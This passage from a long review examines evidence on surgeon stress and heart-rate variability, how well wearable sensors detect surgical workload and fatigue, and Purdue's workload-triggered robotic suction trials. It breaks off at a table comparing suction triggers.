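Grantcharov and colleagues divided each operation into intervals of one, two or five minutes and sorted them by HRV. The intervals when surgeons were most stressed, as indicated by the lowest HRV, contained 47 to 66 percent more events than those when they were least stressed, depending on the measure and the interval length. Tam and colleagues report this finding correctly in their text, but their table reverses it, showing more errors when HRV was highest.

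The difference looks much smaller in HRV itself. Average SDNN was 34.4 milliseconds in minutes with an event and 37.0 in minutes without one, and the standard deviation across minutes was 14.4. If both groups had a bell-shaped distribution with that spread, a randomly chosen minute with an event would show lower HRV than one without an event only about 55 percent of the time. A robot could not use this signal to tell which minutes were dangerous.

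The statistical tests also treated more than 1,400 one-minute intervals as independent, although they came from only 19 operations. One difficult operation could contribute an hour of low HRV and frequent slips, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The findings are also hard to generalize because they come from one person, Rivas, who was one of the paper's authors, according to Infection Control Today.

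### Whether stress causes errors or errors cause stress

If a surgeon nicks a vessel and his heart reacts five seconds later, within the same minute, that minute counts as a stressed one with an event, just as it would if stress had made his hand slip. Grantcharov and colleagues accept that events probably cause stress, but argue that this cannot be the whole explanation because surgeons fail to notice some events and regard others as trivial. They also suggest a snowball effect, in which one slip causes stress and the stress contributes to the next slip.

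A hard step in an operation could also cause both the stress and the errors. The review *Heart rate variability as a measure of mental stress in surgery* describes four neurosurgeons whose heart rate variability fell as they approached a bulging brain artery, was lowest while they clipped it, and recovered afterward. Clipping is delicate even for a calm surgeon, so more errors at that point would not show that stress caused them.

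Grantcharov and colleagues propose comparing the periods just before and just after each event, using a time window that slides along the recording. If stress usually rose before an event, the event could not have caused that rise. The difficulty of the step could still have caused it, so researchers would need to compare the same step across many operations. Researchers in Cornwall planned a broader study in 2025. According to the Health Research Authority's *SOS study*, they will record HRV, eye movements and instrument movements, and relate them to technical performance and patients' outcomes.

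Deliberately stressing a surgeon during a real operation would be unethical, but researchers can test whether reducing stress improves performance. Tam and colleagues describe two randomized simulator experiments of this kind. In one, with 16 trainees, those who learned relaxation and mentally rehearsed the operation were less stressed and worked better as a team. In the other, trainees who had rehearsed mentally also performed better technically during a simulated allergic reaction, but the researchers detected no difference in stress. Mental rehearsal may therefore help because it is practice, not because it reduces stress. Together with Zheng's experiment, these results make it likely that a crisis can worsen performance, but they do not show how much of the decline stress itself causes.

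### The first five minutes in Lyon

Awtry and colleagues' *Association Between Surgeon Stress and Major Surgical Complications* (2025) used chest monitors to measure surgeons' stress in the first five minutes of each operation. Little can go wrong that early, so it is less likely that problems during the operation caused the stress. The study covered 793 operations by 38 senior surgeons in seven specialties at four university hospitals in Lyon. The researchers then recorded major complications, long stays in intensive care and deaths within 30 days.

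They measured stress by the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency variation in heart rate (LF:HF). Low-frequency swings last roughly 7 to 25 seconds each, while high-frequency swings are faster and mostly follow the breath. Researchers have often treated a higher ratio as a sign that the "fight or flight" system is dominating the calming influence of the vagus nerve.

Some people have a high ratio even at rest, so Awtry and colleagues divided each reading by that surgeon's own median. A value of 1 meant a typical start to an operation for that surgeon, and 1.3 meant 30 percent above typical. Half of the resulting values were between 0.71 and 1.32. The study therefore mainly compared each surgeon's more activated starts with their own calmer ones.

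The statistical model adjusted for the surgeon's age and professional status, the time of the incision, and a risk score that combined the patient's illnesses with features of the operation. It also allowed each surgeon to have a different underlying complication rate. After these adjustments, a higher ratio was associated with fewer major complications (odds ratio 0.63, 95 percent confidence interval 0.41 to 0.98).

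HealthDay's *Stressed-Out Surgeon?* (2025) reported the odds ratio of 0.63 as a 37 percent lower risk, but it means 37 percent lower odds. In the study, 18.2 percent of patients had a major complication. From that rate, an odds ratio of 0.63 would lower the risk to about 12.3 percent, a reduction of about a third. The confidence interval corresponds to a risk between 8.4 and 17.9 percent, so the true difference could be large or almost nothing.

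The other outcomes are even less certain. Only 30 patients had a long stay in intensive care, and only 14 died. The odds ratios were 0.34 and 0.18, both in the same direction as the main result, but both confidence intervals just included no effect. Cardiovascular Business' *Heart surgeons may deliver better outcomes during stressful procedures* took this to mean that stress made no difference to these two outcomes, but there were too few cases to tell. Despite that headline, only about a tenth of the operations were on the heart. A strict correction for testing three outcomes would leave none of the results statistically significant.

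More fundamentally, nobody assigned surgeons to different levels of stress. The timing makes it unlikely that a mistake during the operation caused the early reading, but surgeons know a great deal about a case before the first cut, and their stress at the start may depend on the kind of operation.

### Why the two hospital results might differ

Awtry and colleagues, quoted in Cardiovascular Business, favor the idea that modest stress "may stimulate better performance" in people with enough experience and ability to cope. They add that most of the operations were planned, so there may have been too few very stressful cases to reveal any harm. In an accompanying editorial quoted by HealthDay, Yule and colleagues compare surgeons with elite athletes, who can also perform well under pressure.

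Bodily activation is not always unpleasant. *Surgical paradox*, a 2026 study of 19 pediatric surgeons, recorded more activation after surgery, although the surgeons were in a better mood than on days when they did not operate. A surgeon who is alert and absorbed in the work might therefore produce the same heart reading as one who is frightened. This makes it plausible that some arousal is useful, but experience and planned surgery cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because Grantcharov's surgeon was also senior and doing planned operations, and his event rate tended to rise with stress.

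The timing of the measurements may matter more. Readings from the first five minutes reflect a surgeon's state at the start, while Grantcharov's data include later bleeds and awkward stitches. In *Cardiac autonomic and cortisol stress responses to real operations in surgeons*, 16 surgeons had raised heart rates and reduced HRV during the first two hours of surgery, and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose after the first hour. A surgeon could start an operation alert, prevent a complication by paying close attention, and still make more slips during a stressful hour later, so both hospital results could be correct.

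Case difficulty could also produce the Lyon result if early activation was highest in the safer cases. This could happen because a short, low-risk procedure may reach its delicate part almost at once, while a long and dangerous one may spend its first five minutes on routine opening. The risk score should remove some of this difference, but only as far as it captures what the surgeon was doing in those minutes. Greater stress before dangerous operations would not explain the result, because high readings would then have gone with more complications.

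The LF:HF ratio is also a flawed measure of stress. Below about nine breaths a minute, the heart's response to breathing moves from the high-frequency band into the low-frequency band, which raises the ratio. A surgeon who took slow, deep breaths to calm down could therefore register as more stressed. Standing also tends to raise the ratio, and low-frequency variation reflects activity in the vagus nerve as well as the "fight or flight" system.

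For a companion study, *A Familiar Working Environment Influences Surgeon's Stress in the Operating Room* (Awtry, Skinner and colleagues, 2024), the Lyon researchers chose a different measure, RMSSD, partly because breathing disturbs it less. They analyzed 643 operations, again using the first five minutes, and found that surgeons were slightly calmer when they had worked longer with their assistant. RMSSD was about 1.8 percent higher for each additional ten hours together. They suggested that this calm might help explain why other researchers have found fewer complications with familiar teams.

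That interpretation does not fit easily with the later result, in which apparent stress was associated with fewer complications. Both findings could be true, since the effect of familiarity on RMSSD was tiny and teams can help patients in many other ways. But together they do not support a simple rule that patients do better when the surgeon is calmer, or when the surgeon is more stressed. Awtry, Skinner and colleagues also note that they did not adjust for fitness, recent exercise, medicines or diet, all of which can affect HRV.

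Comparisons between surgeons are even harder to interpret. *Mental Stress Assessment and Clinical Application of Wearable Devices as Evaluable Outcomes* followed two surgeons who removed prostates with a robot. The one with the higher heart rate spent less time at the console and his patients lost less blood, which might mean that activation helps or only that he was better at the operation. As the other surgeon gained experience, his heart rate fell and he became faster, which may only show that practice made the operation easier.

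Timing and case mix are the explanations that require the fewest assumptions. Arousal may still be useful, but the Lyon study is no reason to make a surgeon more stressed. Awtry and colleagues say it is unclear whether the change in HRV or its cause is what matters.

### The Yerkes-Dodson curve

People who argue that moderate stress is best often cite the Yerkes-Dodson curve. In its popular form, the curve is an upside-down U, in which performance rises with arousal to a peak and then declines. The peak comes at lower arousal for difficult tasks than for easy ones.

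The psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson published the experiment behind the curve in 1908. They trained mice to choose the lighter of two passages and gave them an electric shock when they chose wrongly. When the passages were easy to tell apart, the mice learned faster with stronger shocks. When the choice was harder, they learned fastest with medium-strength shocks. The experiment measured how quickly mice learned, and later psychologists extended the idea to arousal and skilled performance in people.

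The curve can fit almost any result in surgery, because researchers can place surgeons who do better under stress to the left of the peak and those who do worse to the right. To test the idea, they would have to say in advance where the peak lies, but the curve has no units for specifying this. Neither an LF:HF ratio of 7 nor an RMSSD of 17 milliseconds corresponds to a particular point on it.

The level of arousal at which a surgeon performs best should also change during an operation. A surgeon closing the skin might work well at a level that would be too high for repairing a torn artery. If people do perform difficult tasks best at lower arousal, an emergency raises the surgeon's arousal at the same time as it lowers the best level.

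The hospital data also don't show the stress level at which an individual surgeon performs best. In Lyon there were about 21 operations per surgeon and, on average, fewer than four with a major complication, which is too few to draw a curve. Grantcharov and colleagues had far more data on one surgeon, but that surgeon's event rate tended to rise across the range of stress they observed, with no visible optimum. An engineer who set a robot to step in above some level of stress would therefore be guessing at the threshold, and if it were too low, the robot could step in while the surgeon was alert and working well.

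## Can sensors tell when a surgeon is overloaded or tired?

To set a threshold for robotic assistance, an engineer needs a measurement that tracks the surgeon's state. In simulators, sensors can distinguish easy exercises from hard ones about 80 percent of the time, at least in people whose own recordings helped train the software. There is much less evidence that they can recognize an overloaded surgeon in a real operation. There is even less evidence that they can detect fatigue, because the main classifier experiments used sessions of half an hour or less.

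*Automated task load detection with electroencephalography* (2016) recorded the brain activity of skilled surgeons during simple and complex training exercises, and reported reliable, continuous detection of changes in load. It proposed that a robot could use this information to help automatically during critical periods, or that a display could warn colleagues not to interrupt a surgeon during a difficult maneuver. The display would not change the robot's behavior.

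### What the sensors measure

Sensors measure workload only indirectly, through something physical such as a voltage on the skin. Software reduces a stretch of the recording, called a window, to a few numbers, and a statistical model uses those numbers to estimate workload, usually as "low" or "high". Researchers train the model on earlier windows that they have already labeled low or high.

**Heart.** Electrodes on the chest record the heart's electrical signal, the electrocardiogram (ECG), and software uses the timing of each beat to calculate heart rate and heart rate variability (HRV). In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Heart Rate Variability*, Almuhini, Raza and colleagues (2026) found nine suitable studies of surgeons, with only 74 participants in total. In the pooled data, heart rate was 11.5 beats a minute higher during surgery than in the comparison condition, but the confidence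 interval ran from 5 beats lower to 28 higher. The reviewers then removed two studies that had measured something different, including one that compared two surgical techniques instead of comparing surgery with a baseline. The difference rose to 26.5 beats, with an interval from 18.7 to 34.3. SDNN, an HRV measure, was 13.9 milliseconds lower during surgery, or 9.7 lower after they removed a study with a mismatched baseline.

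The exclusions were reasonable, although the reviewers made them after seeing how much the studies disagreed. But even the clearer results show only that surgeons' hearts behave differently when they operate. Posture, movement and sustained concentration could all produce the same change, and several studies measured the baseline during other work instead of at rest. Almuhini, Raza and colleagues conclude that nobody has established a meaningful HRV threshold for use during an operation. Agarwal and colleagues add that caffeine and alcohol affect HRV, and that talking may too, because it changes breathing. A surgeon who starts explaining a step to a trainee could alter the reading without finding the operation any harder.

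**Brain.** Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp. Software splits the signal into frequency bands and calculates the power in each. Theta waves, at four to eight cycles a second, tend to strengthen over the front of the head when people hold more in working memory. Blinking, jaw clenching and neck muscles also produce voltages on the scalp, which can easily obscure those from the brain. Agarwal and colleagues report that surgeons often find the more complex EEG headsets uncomfortable and distracting, and that they can cause headaches and lose contact with the scalp.

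Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines near-infrared light through the forehead and measures how much comes back, which depends on the oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface. Active areas draw in more oxygenated blood, but this takes several seconds, so fNIRS responds more slowly than EEG. Movement disrupts it less, but changes in blood flow unrelated to thinking can also affect it. Researchers sometimes combine the two methods. *Identification of Cognitive Workload during Surgical Tasks with Multimodal Deep Learning* (2022) used EEG, pupil size and fNIRS at 22 points over the front of the brain, with a new baseline recording before each task.

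An eye tracker films the pupils and calculates where the surgeon is looking. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also widen in dim light, and inside a closed console most of the light comes from the picture of the operation. Eye movements depend on what is in view as well as on how hard the surgeon is thinking.

**Instruments.** A surgical robot can record how its instruments move without attaching anything to the surgeon. Software can calculate speed, smoothness and path length from these data, which researchers have so far mostly used to judge skill. *Multimodal deep learning for objective skill assessment in robot-assisted vesico-urethral anastomosis* describes earlier systems that were more than 90 percent accurate, but on short exercises with plastic models. Skill hardly changes during an operation, while workload can change within seconds. Speed is also an ambiguous sign of strain,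 because the sleep-deprived surgeons in Dresden moved more slowly while Zheng's stressed students moved faster.

### Two experiments with a da Vinci research robot

In *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, Barragan, Yang and colleagues (2022) built a workload classifier to trigger robotic help. They trained and tested it on two sets of recordings from Purdue University.

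| | EEG only | EEG and eye tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 | 10 students |
| Sessions per person | 4, on different days | 1 |
| Exercise | Moving pegs | Passing a needle |
| Labeled "low workload" | Normal controls | No bleeding |
| Labeled "high workload" | Reversed controls, so that moving the hand right moved the instrument left | The cavity filled with simulated blood |
| Each session | Six 5-minute trials, half of them hard | Ten 3-minute trials, alternating easy and hard |
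| Data for the final test | Sessions not used for training | The last 20% of each person's data |
| Best accuracy | 78%, from 170 seconds of data | 80.25%, from 125 seconds of data |

In the first experiment, the software cut the signals from 32 electrodes into five-second pieces and calculated the power in four frequency bands at each electrode, which gave 128 numbers per piece. A neural network then classified sequences of these pieces as low or high. Its accuracy rose from 68 percent with 10 seconds of data to 78 percent with 100 seconds.

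For the second experiment, Barragan and colleagues averaged the EEG into four numbers and added five measures from the eyes: pupil size, the number and average length of pauses in gaze, the distance the gaze traveled, and how clustered the pauses were. With the eye measures added, accuracy was only about two percentage points lower for a 25-second window than for a 75-second one. Half the trials in each experiment were hard, so guessing would have been right about 50 percent of the time.

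The first experiment had the stricter test. Its model still worked on a different day, even though EEG readings vary from day to day, partly because the cap never sits in exactly the same place. In the second experiment, the last fifth of a half-hour session was only six minutes, or about one easy trial and one hard one per person. A three-minute trial has room for only one 125-second window without overlap, so the best result rests on roughly 20 separate windows from ten people. Sixteen correct answers out of 20 would be compatible with a true accuracy between about 56 and 94 percent. Overlapping windows produce many more predictions but add little new information.

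### Why a hard task is not the same as an overloaded surgeon

Barragan and colleagues labeled every window by the task, so a participant who had mastered the reversed controls by the fourth day still counted as "high workload", and one who struggled with the normal controls on the first day counted as "low". The model could therefore score well by recognizing the task, without detecting how the person was coping.

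The sensors could also have detected differences between the two tasks other than mental effort. Reversed controls change how people move and tense their muscles. The researchers used basic frequency filters so that the processing could run in real time, but these would not have removed all the muscle and eye signals from the EEG. Theta waves were stronger during the harder task, as expected, but so were alpha waves (8 to 12 cycles a second), which Agarwal and colleagues describe as weakening during demanding tasks. The EEG pattern is therefore not clear evidence of higher workload.

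In the bleeding experiment, the blood changed the picture on the screen, which could have affected people's pupils and where they looked. Part of the 80 percent accuracy may therefore come from detecting blood, which the suction robot's camera software could already do without a sensor on the surgeon.

Overload occurs when a task demands more than a person can give. Even a perfect measure of effort would not identify it, because a surgeon can work very hard and still perform well. Researchers would also need to know whether the surgeon's performance had slipped, or whether the surgeon had attention to spare for a second task. Questionnaires can help, but their results may differ from a classifier's. In the later suction trial by Barragan and colleagues, participants rated their workload lower with automatic suction, but the classifier's average index did not change detectably.

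### Heartbeats and a memory task

Jin, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026) made the easy and hard conditions look more alike in *ECG-Only Cognitive Workload State Classification in Laparoscopic Training*. Surgical trainees moved pegs with hand-held keyhole instruments under four conditions. In one, they only moved pegs. In the others, they also listened to a series of items and did a 0-back, 1-back or 2-back task. The 1-back and 2-back tasks required them to compare each item with the one heard one or two places earlier, while the 0-back task required no memory of earlier items. Moving pegs alone and the 0-back condition counted as low workload, and the 1-back and 2-back conditions counted as high.

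The view and the manual task were the same throughout. Trainees answered aloud in the 0-back task too, so the difference between low and high was not simply whether they were speaking. Their ratings supported the labels, averaging 44 in the low conditions and 68 in the high ones on the SURG-TLX, a version of the NASA-TLX adapted for surgery. Jin and colleagues nevertheless caution that their labels describe the conditions and are not direct measurements of anyone's workload.

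A model that used the whole ECG waveform had a balanced accuracy of 86.5 percent for 25-second blocks, compared with 64.9 percent for a model that used only heart rate and HRV, the usual measures in studies of surgeons. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of low blocks and the share of high blocks that a model gets right.

The waveform may contain information about workload that HRV leaves out, or the model may have learned to recognize individual runs. Each trainee did each condition once, in a three-minute run with four 25-second blocks. The researchers trained the model on three blocks and tested it on the remaining one, with only 20 seconds between blocks. The model could therefore have relied on details specific to the run, such as electrode position or the trainee's posture, which the full waveform preserves and HRV mostly discards. Repeating each condition on another day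 would show how much this matters.

### Testing on new people

One surgeon's heart rate variability at rest may be lower than another's during a crisis. A model trained on one person's recordings can adjust to that person's patterns, but hospitals would also use it on surgeons who weren't in its training data. Researchers can test how well a model works on new people by training it on everyone except one participant, testing it on that participant, and repeating this for each participant. Neither Barragan and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues did this.

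Some other recent models did, with very different kinds of labels. *HRV-Based Surrogate Classification in Surgical Environments Using Personalised Labelling and Sequence Modelling* (Almuhini, Ahanathapillai and colleagues, 2026) recorded the heartbeats of seven consultant surgeons during 27 real bowel operations. *MultiPhysio-HRC* (2025) recorded heart, skin, muscle and breathing signals from people working with industrial robots. The table also includes a model from *Estimating cognitive workload in robot assisted surgery* (Atheef and Powar, 2026), built from the EEG of 25 people with varying experience of robotic surgery.

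| Model | What it had to predict | Tested on new people? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barragan and colleagues, EEG | Normal or reversed controls | No, but on a different day | 78% accuracy |
| Barragan and colleagues, EEG and eyes | Bleeding or no bleeding | No | 80% accuracy |
| Jin and colleagues | Easier or harder memory condition | No | 86.5% balanced accuracy |
| Almuhini, Ahanathapillai and colleagues | Whether HRV was below the surgeon's own baseline | Yes | About as good as on known surgeons, sometimes better |
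| Atheef and Powar | Average strength of the EEG signal | No | R² of 0.93 to 0.99 |
| *MultiPhysio-HRC* | The person's own rating of mental load, in three levels | Yes | F1 score of 0.39 |

The study of the seven consultants is unusually relevant because it used real operations, but its labels are circular. Almuhini, Ahanathapillai and colleagues had no independent record of stress, so they labeled a minute "stress" whenever the surgeon's SDNN fell below that surgeon's average before the operation. They then trained the model on other statistics from the same heart signal. The model's success on new surgeons shows that it could reproduce a rule about HRV. The researchers acknowledge this and call the labels "surrogate" states.

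Atheef and Powar's study has the same problem, but more severely. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a model accounts for, so 0.99 is nearly perfect. But their model predicted the average EEG activity in each brain region, which they used as a stand-in for workload, and its inputs included statistics of the same EEG, such as its average. They also cut the recordings into one-second pieces that overlapped by half, then split each person's data between training and testing. Unless they kept neighboring pieces together, some test pieces shared half their data with training pieces.

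Of the six results in the table, only the one from *MultiPhysio-HRC* was both tested on new people and based on labels that came from neither the task nor the sensors. It is also the weakest, with an F1 score of 0.39. The F1 score accounts for missed cases and false alarms. A perfect model would score 1, and guessing among three equally common levels would score about 0.33. Factory work is different from surgery, and three levels are harder to tell apart than two, so this result does not predict how a surgical model would perform. But it is a reason to expect some drop from 80 percent when a model is used on a new surgeon.

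### How many alerts would be right?

Even if 80 percent accuracy carried over to the operating room, most alerts could be false. A three-hour operation contains 432 windows of 25 seconds. Suppose that workload is high in 10 percent of them, or about 43. Suppose also that the system flags 80 percent of the high-workload windows (its sensitivity) and raises no alert in 80 percent of the others (its specificity).

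Correct alerts: 43.2 × 0.8 ≈ 35

False alerts: 388.8 × 0.2 ≈ 78

The system would give 112 alerts, or one every minute and a half on average. Only about 31 percent of them would be correct, and the system would still miss nine high-workload windows. False alerts outnumber correct ones because there are nine times as many ordinary windows as high-workload ones.

These numbers are only an illustration, because different combinations of sensitivity and specificity can give an overall accuracy of 80 percent. In an experiment with equal numbers of easy and hard windows, each system below would be 80 percent accurate.

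| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 35 | 78 | 31% |
| 95% | 65% | 41 | 136 | 23% |
| 65% | 95% | 28 | 19 | 59% |

Accuracy is even less informative during the operation itself, since a system that never gave an alert would be right in 90 percent of the windows. Sensitivity alone can mislead too. Agarwal and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 100 percent for EEG in detecting mental demand, but a system that flagged every moment would also reach 100 percent.

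The share of correct alerts also depends on how often workload is high during the operation. If workload were high 30 percent of the time, 63 percent of the first system's alerts would be right. In an easy operation where workload was high 10 percent of the time, the system's specificity would have to rise to 91 percent for half its alerts to be right.

Waiting for two high readings in a row could reduce false alerts. If errors in successive windows were independent, this would raise the share of correct alerts from 31 to about 64 percent, but it would also lower sensitivity to 64 percent and add another 25 seconds of delay. Successive windows are not independent, however, because a difficult step can last for several minutes, as can a conversation or a loose electrode that causes false readings. If the second window usually repeats the first one's error, waiting for it gains very little.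 The calculation also cannot show whether the 78 false windows would form 78 short false alarms or a few long ones. To find out, researchers would have to run the system through whole operations and count separate episodes.

### Delay, lost signals and personal baselines

Collecting data in windows causes delay even without a second reading. If an artery starts to bleed at the beginning of a 25-second window, the software needs 25 seconds to collect a full window of data from the bleed. It could slide the window forward and update its estimate every few seconds, but at first most of the data would still come from the calm period before the bleed. The EEG-only model was most accurate with almost three minutes of data. In the study of real bowel operations, the best models most often used 10 to 20 minutes of data, and a surgeon might find and close a bleeding vessel in less time than that.

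Sensors also lose data. Jin and colleagues excluded three of their 20 trainees because of poor ECG signals, and a fourth had no usable recording in the hardest condition. Atheef and Powar discarded 10 to 15 percent of their EEG segments. Researchers can remove bad data before they calculate accuracy, but a robot in an operating room would have to do something while the signal was missing. The published accuracy figures do not cover those periods.

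A missed heartbeat can be harder to notice than a lost signal. Suppose a surgeon's heart beats about every 700 milliseconds and the RMSSD, the HRV measure based on differences between neighboring gaps between beats, is 25 milliseconds over a 25-second window. If the sensor misses a single beat, two gaps merge into one of about 1,400 milliseconds, and the RMSSD jumps to roughly 170. Software that did not correct the error would report deep relaxation when the sensor only had poor contact. Only four of the 17 studies in *Heart rate variability as a measure of mental stress in surgery* corrected such errors.

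Because people differ so much, most systems compare each surgeon with a personal baseline. Heart rate in the pooled studies was about 27 beats a minute higher during surgery, so a trigger that compared surgeons with their own resting state might stay on for the whole operation. The Lyon study instead used each surgeon's usual reading at the start of an operation, which avoids this problem but requires recordings from several operations. A baseline can also go out of date if the surgeon drinks coffee or starts a medicine that slows the heart.

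A classifier may also need labeled examples from each new user. The second Purdue model was trained on about the first 18 minutes of each participant's session, which included both easy and hard trials. A hospital could collect similar data from surgeons in a simulator, but it would have to check that the model still worked in a real operation and weeks later. Fitting the sensors also takes time. Jin and colleagues needed about 20 minutes per trainee to fit even relatively simple ECG equipment, including the walk to a private room.

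Calibration can also refer to a model's scores. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 windows a score of 0.8, workload should be high in about 80 of them. Jin and colleagues state that their scores do not have this property, so a score of 0.8 cannot be read as an 80 percent chance that the surgeon was under high workload. An engineer could still choose an alert threshold by trial and error. A lower threshold would catch more high-workload windows but cause more false alerts.

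### Fatigue that builds over hours

A system that detects sudden jumps in workload can compare the present minute with the previous ten. Fatigue hardly changes in ten minutes, so a fatigue detector has to compare the surgeon's current signal with one recorded hours or days earlier, when the same surgeon was rested. The surgeon was usually doing a different step or a different operation then, so any change in the signal could come from the work rather than from fatigue.

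Heart signals may even change in the wrong direction as surgeons tire. *Heart rate variability as a measure of mental stress in surgery* studied eight surgeons on 24-hour shifts. The researchers measured HRV at rest at the start, after 12 hours and at the end. The surgeons rated themselves more tired as the shift went on, but three measures of HRV rose, as if they were under less stress. HRV correlated with how stressed the surgeons felt but not with how tired they felt. A robot that offered help when HRV was low would have been least likely to offer it at the end of the shift. In the Dresden trial, the surgeons' heart rate did not differ detectably when they were short of sleep.

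EEG is similarly ambiguous. Atheef and Powar note that researchers associate slow brain waves, including theta, with both drowsiness and mental work. Strong theta waves could therefore come from a rested surgeon concentrating or an exhausted one struggling to stay awake, and the two might need different help.

The workload experiments cannot resolve this. Barragan and colleagues alternated easy and hard trials in their bleeding experiment, which spread any gradual tiring almost evenly across the two workload labels. That makes the workload comparison fairer, but it also means the model could not be trained to detect fatigue from these data. To train a fatigue detector, researchers would need recordings of the same people doing the same task both rested and tired, in random order over several days.

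A short test between operations might be more practical than continuous sensing. Agarwal and colleagues describe one that finds the frequency at which a flashing light starts to look continuous, an indirect measure of mental function. The test is the same whatever the operation, so a hospital could compare a surgeon's results across a day. But lighting and biological differences between people also affect the result, and the surgeon has to stop working to take the test.

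Detecting muscle fatigue requires another type of sensor, electromyography (EMG), which records a muscle's electrical activity through the skin. As a muscle tires, the signal typically grows stronger and shifts toward lower frequencies. In *Localized Muscular Fatigue in Robotic-Assisted Laparoscopic Surgery*, Caballero, Pérez-Salazar and colleagues (2025) measured seven muscle groups on each side of the body in eight surgeons who had never used a surgical robot. Compared with ordinary keyhole instruments, the robot caused less muscle fatigue in novices but more in experienced keyhole surgeons.

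Their models predicted muscle fatigue closely, but all 25 sessions contributed data to both training and testing, so the result may not apply to a new surgeon or even a new session. Even a reliable muscle sensor would not measure alertness, because a surgeon who has not slept can still have rested arms.

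## What happened when sensed workload switched on robotic help?

Researchers at Purdue University connected their workload classifier to a robotic suction arm and tested the combination in a simulator. Participants finished a sewing exercise about two and a half minutes sooner with the arm than when they did the suction themselves, and they rated the work as less demanding. This suggests that automatic suction helps, but it is much weaker evidence that sensing workload does, because the researchers compared the arm only with manual suction, not with the same arm running without the workload trigger.

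### How the suction system worked

In the trial by Barragan and colleagues, participants sat at the console of a da Vinci research robot and passed a needle through a model cavity that filled with simulated blood. They steered two instrument arms, while a third arm held the suction tube. A classifier used data from an EEG cap and eye-tracking glasses to rate their workload as low or high.

The suction arm acted only when the rating was high. A second program, trained on 180 images from the simulator, marked the pools of blood in the camera picture and picked the largest. It converted the center of that pool into a position in the cavity, and the arm moved there in a straight line. The arm did not steer around the other instruments, so the participant had to keep clear, guided by a marker in their view that showed where the arm was heading.

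The system thus used the workload rating to determine whether the arm could act and the camera picture to determine where it went. Barragan and colleagues do not state what score counted as high, how many seconds of data the live system used, or whether the arm stopped partway through a movement when the rating fell. An engineer would need these details to reproduce the trigger.

Participants rarely took back control of the suction tube, but they could do so to clear blood if the classifier missed a difficult moment. The paper describes no way for them to start the automatic suction while the rating was low, to refuse it before the arm moved, or to keep the arm out of part of the cavity. The power to stop is the only one of the four powers of surgeon authority that they clearly had.

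### The suction trial

The participants practiced until they were proficient and did both versions of the exercise the next day. In the manual version, they pressed a pedal to switch the hand controls between the needle instruments and the suction tube. The table gives averages for each version.

| Measure | Manual suction | Workload-triggered suction |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 486 s | 334 s |
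| Switches between tools | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| Time first needle instrument was idle | 48% | 21% |
| Time second needle instrument was idle | 55% | 37% |
| Time suction arm was idle | 82% | 70% |
| Share of the camera picture showing blood | 13% | 14% |
| NASA-TLX | 35.1 | 23.0 |
| Workload index from the sensors | 0.585 | 0.527 |

The results cover ten participants. The published test statistic implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 75 to 229 seconds for the time saved, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, Barragan and colleagues do not report the order in which participants did the two versions, and anyone who did the automatic version second would have had extra practice.

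The NASA-TLX score here is the sum of six ratings on ten-point scales, so its maximum is 60 instead of the usual 100. All six ratings fell significantly, and time pressure fell the most, from 6.6 to 3.9. Participants knew which version they were using, which could have influenced their answers.

The sensor-based index did not differ significantly between the versions (p = 0.14). This is not good evidence that workload stayed the same, because the confidence interval runs from a drop of about 0.14 to a rise of about 0.02. The p-value is consistent with a test on eight people, while the p-values for blood and for the suction arm's idle time are consistent with tests on ten. The methods section also mentions eight participants, so two people's sensor data may be missing.

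Barragan and colleagues suggest that the suction tube sometimes blocked the view, which created new mental work. Another possibility is that participants spent more of each minute sewing. They may have found the exercise easier overall even though the average minute was about as demanding.

### Where the time went

Multiplying the averages in the table gives rough estimates of how long the first needle instrument was moving: 253 seconds with manual suction (52 percent of 486) and 264 seconds with automatic suction (79 percent of 334). The sewing itself therefore took about as long in both versions. The arm saved time almost entirely by reducing how long the needle stood still because the participant was busy with the blood.

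Any arm that did the suction competently could have saved that time, however it was switched on. An earlier experiment at Purdue supports this. In *SACHETS*, Barragan, Chanci and colleagues (2021) compared surgeon-controlled suction with an arm that found and removed blood automatically, apparently without a workload trigger. Users finished 161 seconds faster with the automatic arm, close to the 152 seconds saved in the later trial, and reported less workload.

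Noguera's master's thesis on the same project, *Controlling Cognitive Demands with Semi-Autonomous Suction Framework for Robotic-assisted Surgery*, describes both user studies. The first compared manual suction with the automatic arm, and the second compared it with the workload-triggered arm. Neither compared the two automatic versions with each other. Comparing 161 seconds with 152 across separate studies is a poor substitute, because the participants and the details of the exercise may have differed.

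The automatic arm in *SACHETS* reduced the blood in view, while the workload-triggered arm left about as much as manual suction did. Blood may have collected while the trigger kept the arm idle. If so, the trigger made suction slightly less effective, but differences between the studies could also explain the result.

The trigger may not have been responding to workload. Barragan and colleagues trained the classifier to separate bleeding trials from blood-free ones, so it may have been detecting bleeding after a delay. They acknowledge that the system could not distinguish bleeding from other causes of a raised reading.

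### Two more reports from the same group

Two later papers from Purdue also found benefits from workload-triggered suction. Participants in both studies performed better with it and reported less workload. Yang, Barragan and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive Human-Robotic Interaction Architecture for Augmenting Surgery Performance*, tested nine new surgical trainees with and without this assistance. The trainees' gaze and brain activity also suggested less workload, unlike the index in the earlier trial. Yang, Layadi and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Human-Robotic Interaction for Robotic-assisted Surgical Settings*, tested 15 participants in the same way.

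These are probably not independent confirmations. Both papers describe a classifier built from ten people's recordings and report its accuracy as 77.9 percent, so they very likely used the same recordings. Barragan and colleagues also trained a classifier on ten people doing a bleeding exercise. Some people may also have taken part in more than one test of the suction arm. The participant counts of the three trials add up to 34, but there were only 15 different people if the groups overlapped completely.

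The choice of comparison matters more than the overlap. All three trials compared workload-triggered suction with no automatic suction. More participants would make the benefit of the whole system more certain, but would not show how much of it came from the trigger.

The experiments also do not show whether the arm would help a tired surgeon. In Barragan's trial the exercise took five to eight minutes on average, and the researchers did not test anyone after a night on call.

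### The missing comparison

To test whether sensing workload helps, researchers would need to keep the arm and the exercise the same and change only what starts the suction. Each version in this table differs from the one above it in one way.

| Version | What starts the suction | What the change might add |
|---|---|---|
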